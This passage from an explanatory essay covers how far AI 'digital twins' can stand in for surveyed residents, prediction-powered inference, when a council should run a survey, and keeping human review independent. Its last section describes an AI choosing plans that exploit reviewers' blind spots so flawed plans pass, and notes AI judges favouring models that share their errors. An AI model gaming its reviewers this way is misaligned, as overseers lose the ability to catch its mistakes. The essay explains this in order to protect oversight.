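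On 385 questions from Pew's American surveys, GPT-4o was worth about 58 people, the most of the eight models tested. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split question. For pupils' chances of answering 412 maths questions correctly, every model was worth about 20 people or fewer. The figure of 58 may be too high, because the survey data were public before GPT-4o came out and its training data may have included some of the results. The eight models are now fairly old, so newer ones could score higher.

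The errors reported in earlier sections allow a rougher estimate. On an evenly split yes/no question, a random sample of n people misses the true percentage by an average of about 40/√n points. Pew's twins missed by an average of 12 points, about the error expected from a random sample of 11 people. This is close to the finding by Peng and colleagues that their twins estimated an average about as well as 10 people would.

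By the same rule, the average errors that Mercer and Lau found in real surveys are what a random sample of about 240 people would give for panels recruited at random, and 48 for panels that people sign up for on their own. Those surveys usually have thousands of respondents, so errors that respondents share greatly reduce the value of human surveys too. The comparison with models is rough because the studies used different questions, but it suggests that a good model may already be about as accurate as a poor survey on the averages of familiar questions, and that neither is close to a good survey.

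The number applies only to questions like those used to calculate it. A model worth 58 people on familiar political questions might be worth 2 on a local dispute, and the council couldn't tell without asking some residents.

### Correcting a model with a few real answers

If the council has to ask some residents anyway, it can combine their answers with the model's. Angelopoulos and colleagues described one method in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. It works as follows for a town of 10,000 adults:

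1. The model predicts an answer for every adult. It predicts that 60 per cent support closing the street.
2. The council asks 100 adults, chosen at random. Of these, 45 support closure.
3. The council looks up what the model predicted for the same 100 people. It had predicted that 58 would support closure, so it was 13 points too high.
4. The council subtracts this error from the prediction for the whole town, which gives 60 − 13 = 47 per cent.

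One can also see this as adjusting the survey result. According to the model, the 100 people sampled happened to be slightly less favourable than the town as a whole (58 per cent against 60), so the method raises the survey result from 45 per cent to 47.

If the model is poor, this adjustment mostly adds noise. A later version of the method therefore gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = survey average + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for the people surveyed).

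With λ at 0, the council ignores the model. If ρ now stands for the correlation across people between the model's predictions and real answers, the best weight is ρ multiplied by the standard deviation of the real answers and divided by that of the predictions. The model then explains a share ρ² of the variance in people's answers, and only the remaining 1 − ρ² causes uncertainty. With unlimited model answers, a survey of n people is therefore as precise as an ordinary survey of

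n / (1 − ρ²)

people. The table shows what this means for a survey of 100. The last column assumes that the council applies the full adjustment, as in the four steps, and that predictions vary as much as real answers.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Value of 100 people, best weight | Value of 100 people, full adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 63 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 100 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 167 |
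| 0.9 | 526 | 500 |

At the mega-study's average correlation of 0.20, digital twins would reduce the number of interviews the council needs by only 4 per cent. Using them carelessly would be like discarding more than a third of the survey. At a correlation of 0.7, the council would need to interview roughly half as many people. Because of the information bound, reaching 0.7 may take more data about each person as well as a better model.

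Kohli cites a similar limit that Dorner and colleagues proved for using one AI model to judge another. If the judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge can more than halve the number of human verdicts required.

The method's advantage is that it corrects for the model's overall bias. The council uses the survey to measure this bias and subtracts it, so a model that overestimates everyone's support by 30 points is as useful as an unbiased one. But the model must be able to tell supporters from opponents. If it gives everyone the same answer, it contributes nothing, even if it gets the town's total exactly right.

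A council with a very small survey might do better to use the model's total directly. If the model's totals on similar questions have been as accurate as a survey of 10 people, and the model is as likely to be too high as too low, then a survey of 20 people plus the model is worth a survey of about 30. With 1,000 people, the model's total would still add only 10, whereas the correction based on individual predictions would add about 42 at a correlation of 0.2.

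Neither approach fixes a survey whose respondents are unrepresentative. If only the residents who love cars reply, the council's correction will bias the model towards their opinion.

### When to ask

A survey takes money and residents' time. The usual rule from decision theory is to run one when the expected improvement in the decision is worth more than that money and time. An earlier example calculated such an improvement for an AI that could learn a person's verdict before closing the street, but a survey, unlike that verdict, can be wrong.

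Suppose that closing the street is worth £100,000 to the town if most residents support it, and costs the town £150,000 if most oppose it and the council has to reverse the change. Leaving the street open is worth nothing either way. A model gives a 70 per cent chance that most residents support closure. If the council decides now, closing the street has an expected value of

0.7 × £100,000 − 0.3 × £150,000 = £25,000,

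so it should close the street. It could instead run a survey that identifies the majority correctly 90 per cent of the time.

There is a 63 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.9) that residents support closure and the survey correctly reports this, and a 3 per cent chance (0.3 × 0.1) that they oppose it but the survey wrongly reports support. In both cases the council closes the street. If the survey reports opposition, the council leaves the street open and gains nothing. The expected value is now

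0.63 × £100,000 − 0.03 × £150,000 = £58,500.

The survey therefore improves the decision by £33,500 on average, and the council should run it if it costs £5,000.

If the model had given a 97 per cent chance that most residents supported the closure, the same survey would be worth nothing. Even if the survey found opposition, the chance of majority support would still be 78 per cent, and closing the street is the better choice whenever that chance is above 60 per cent. The council would close the street either way, so it would have no reason to spend £5,000 on the survey.

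The rule therefore depends heavily on whether the model's confidence is justified. If the model's stated confidence is 97 per cent but it is right only 70 per cent of the time in such cases, a council following the rule would skip a survey worth £33,500. Agreement between models can easily create false confidence. A council that treated Kohli's nine judges as independent would think their unanimous verdicts were almost certainly right, although about one in 11 was wrong.

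The council therefore needs a record of how often similar predictions were right, and it can only get one by asking people. It makes sense to run a small survey on randomly chosen questions now and then, even when the rule is against it. A new type of question has no such record, so the council should assume much more uncertainty, which usually makes asking people worthwhile if the stakes are high.

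The calculation also leaves out the value of new suggestions, such as closing the street from nine o'clock, and residents' right to a say, so a survey that only just fails the test is probably still worth running.

### Keeping the check independent

Human review of an AI system's output is more useful when the reviewers don't make the same mistakes as the system. AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* that building a system to satisfy a model of its reviewers makes their later checks less independent.

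In one thought experiment, a very capable AI designs a mass transit system for a new city. The AI's designers first test it on invented cities, and its plans look good to them. If the AI knows about transport but not about what people approve of, a plan that looks good is probably good, because the AI could not have chosen it to please them. If the AI chose the plan partly by predicting human approval, the plan may look good only because the AI learned what reviewers like to see. The designers' judgement is then no longer an independent test, because the AI has already used a copy of it to choose the plan.

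Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans have a serious flaw. If reviewers catch 80 of these and approve everything else, 20 of the 920 approved plans are flawed, or about 2 per cent. Now suppose the AI has learned which flaws reviewers notice, and its 100 flawed plans mostly have flaws they tend to miss. The reviewers might then catch only 20, so 80 of the 980 approved plans are flawed, or about 8 per cent. Because the reviewers would find fewer flaws than before, they might conclude that the AI had improved.

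Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam. A student's score reflects what she knows if she studied the subject, but if she studied only past exams, it partly reflects her skill at passing exams. They also point out that a system with a good psychological model of people is closer to being able to manipulate them.

Leaving out models of people doesn't solve the problem completely. If the designers reject bad-looking plans and adjust the system until the plans look good, they also select for plans that fool them, though more slowly. It is also hard to build a useful AI without giving it information about people. A transit system is for passengers, so even describing the task reveals something about what people want, and any model trained on human writing has learned a great deal about them.

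Transit is also an unusually easy example, because engineers can measure travel times and delays without asking anyone's opinion. Much of what people value can't be measured this way, and an AI that didn't model people at all could hardly help with it. The argument therefore seems more persuasive as a reason to check models of people than as a reason to avoid them altogether. Whoever trains the system should withhold some of the evidence from it to use for checking.

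A second AI may not be an independent reviewer. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers without seeing the correct ones, and found that judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own, even after adjusting for accuracy. One large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent.

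A council that uses an AI to plan the street could train it on some residents' answers and have a different random group review the plan. The AI would still be trained on roughly what residents like, so the council should also check something that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as whether the pharmacist's van can still reach her door at eight.
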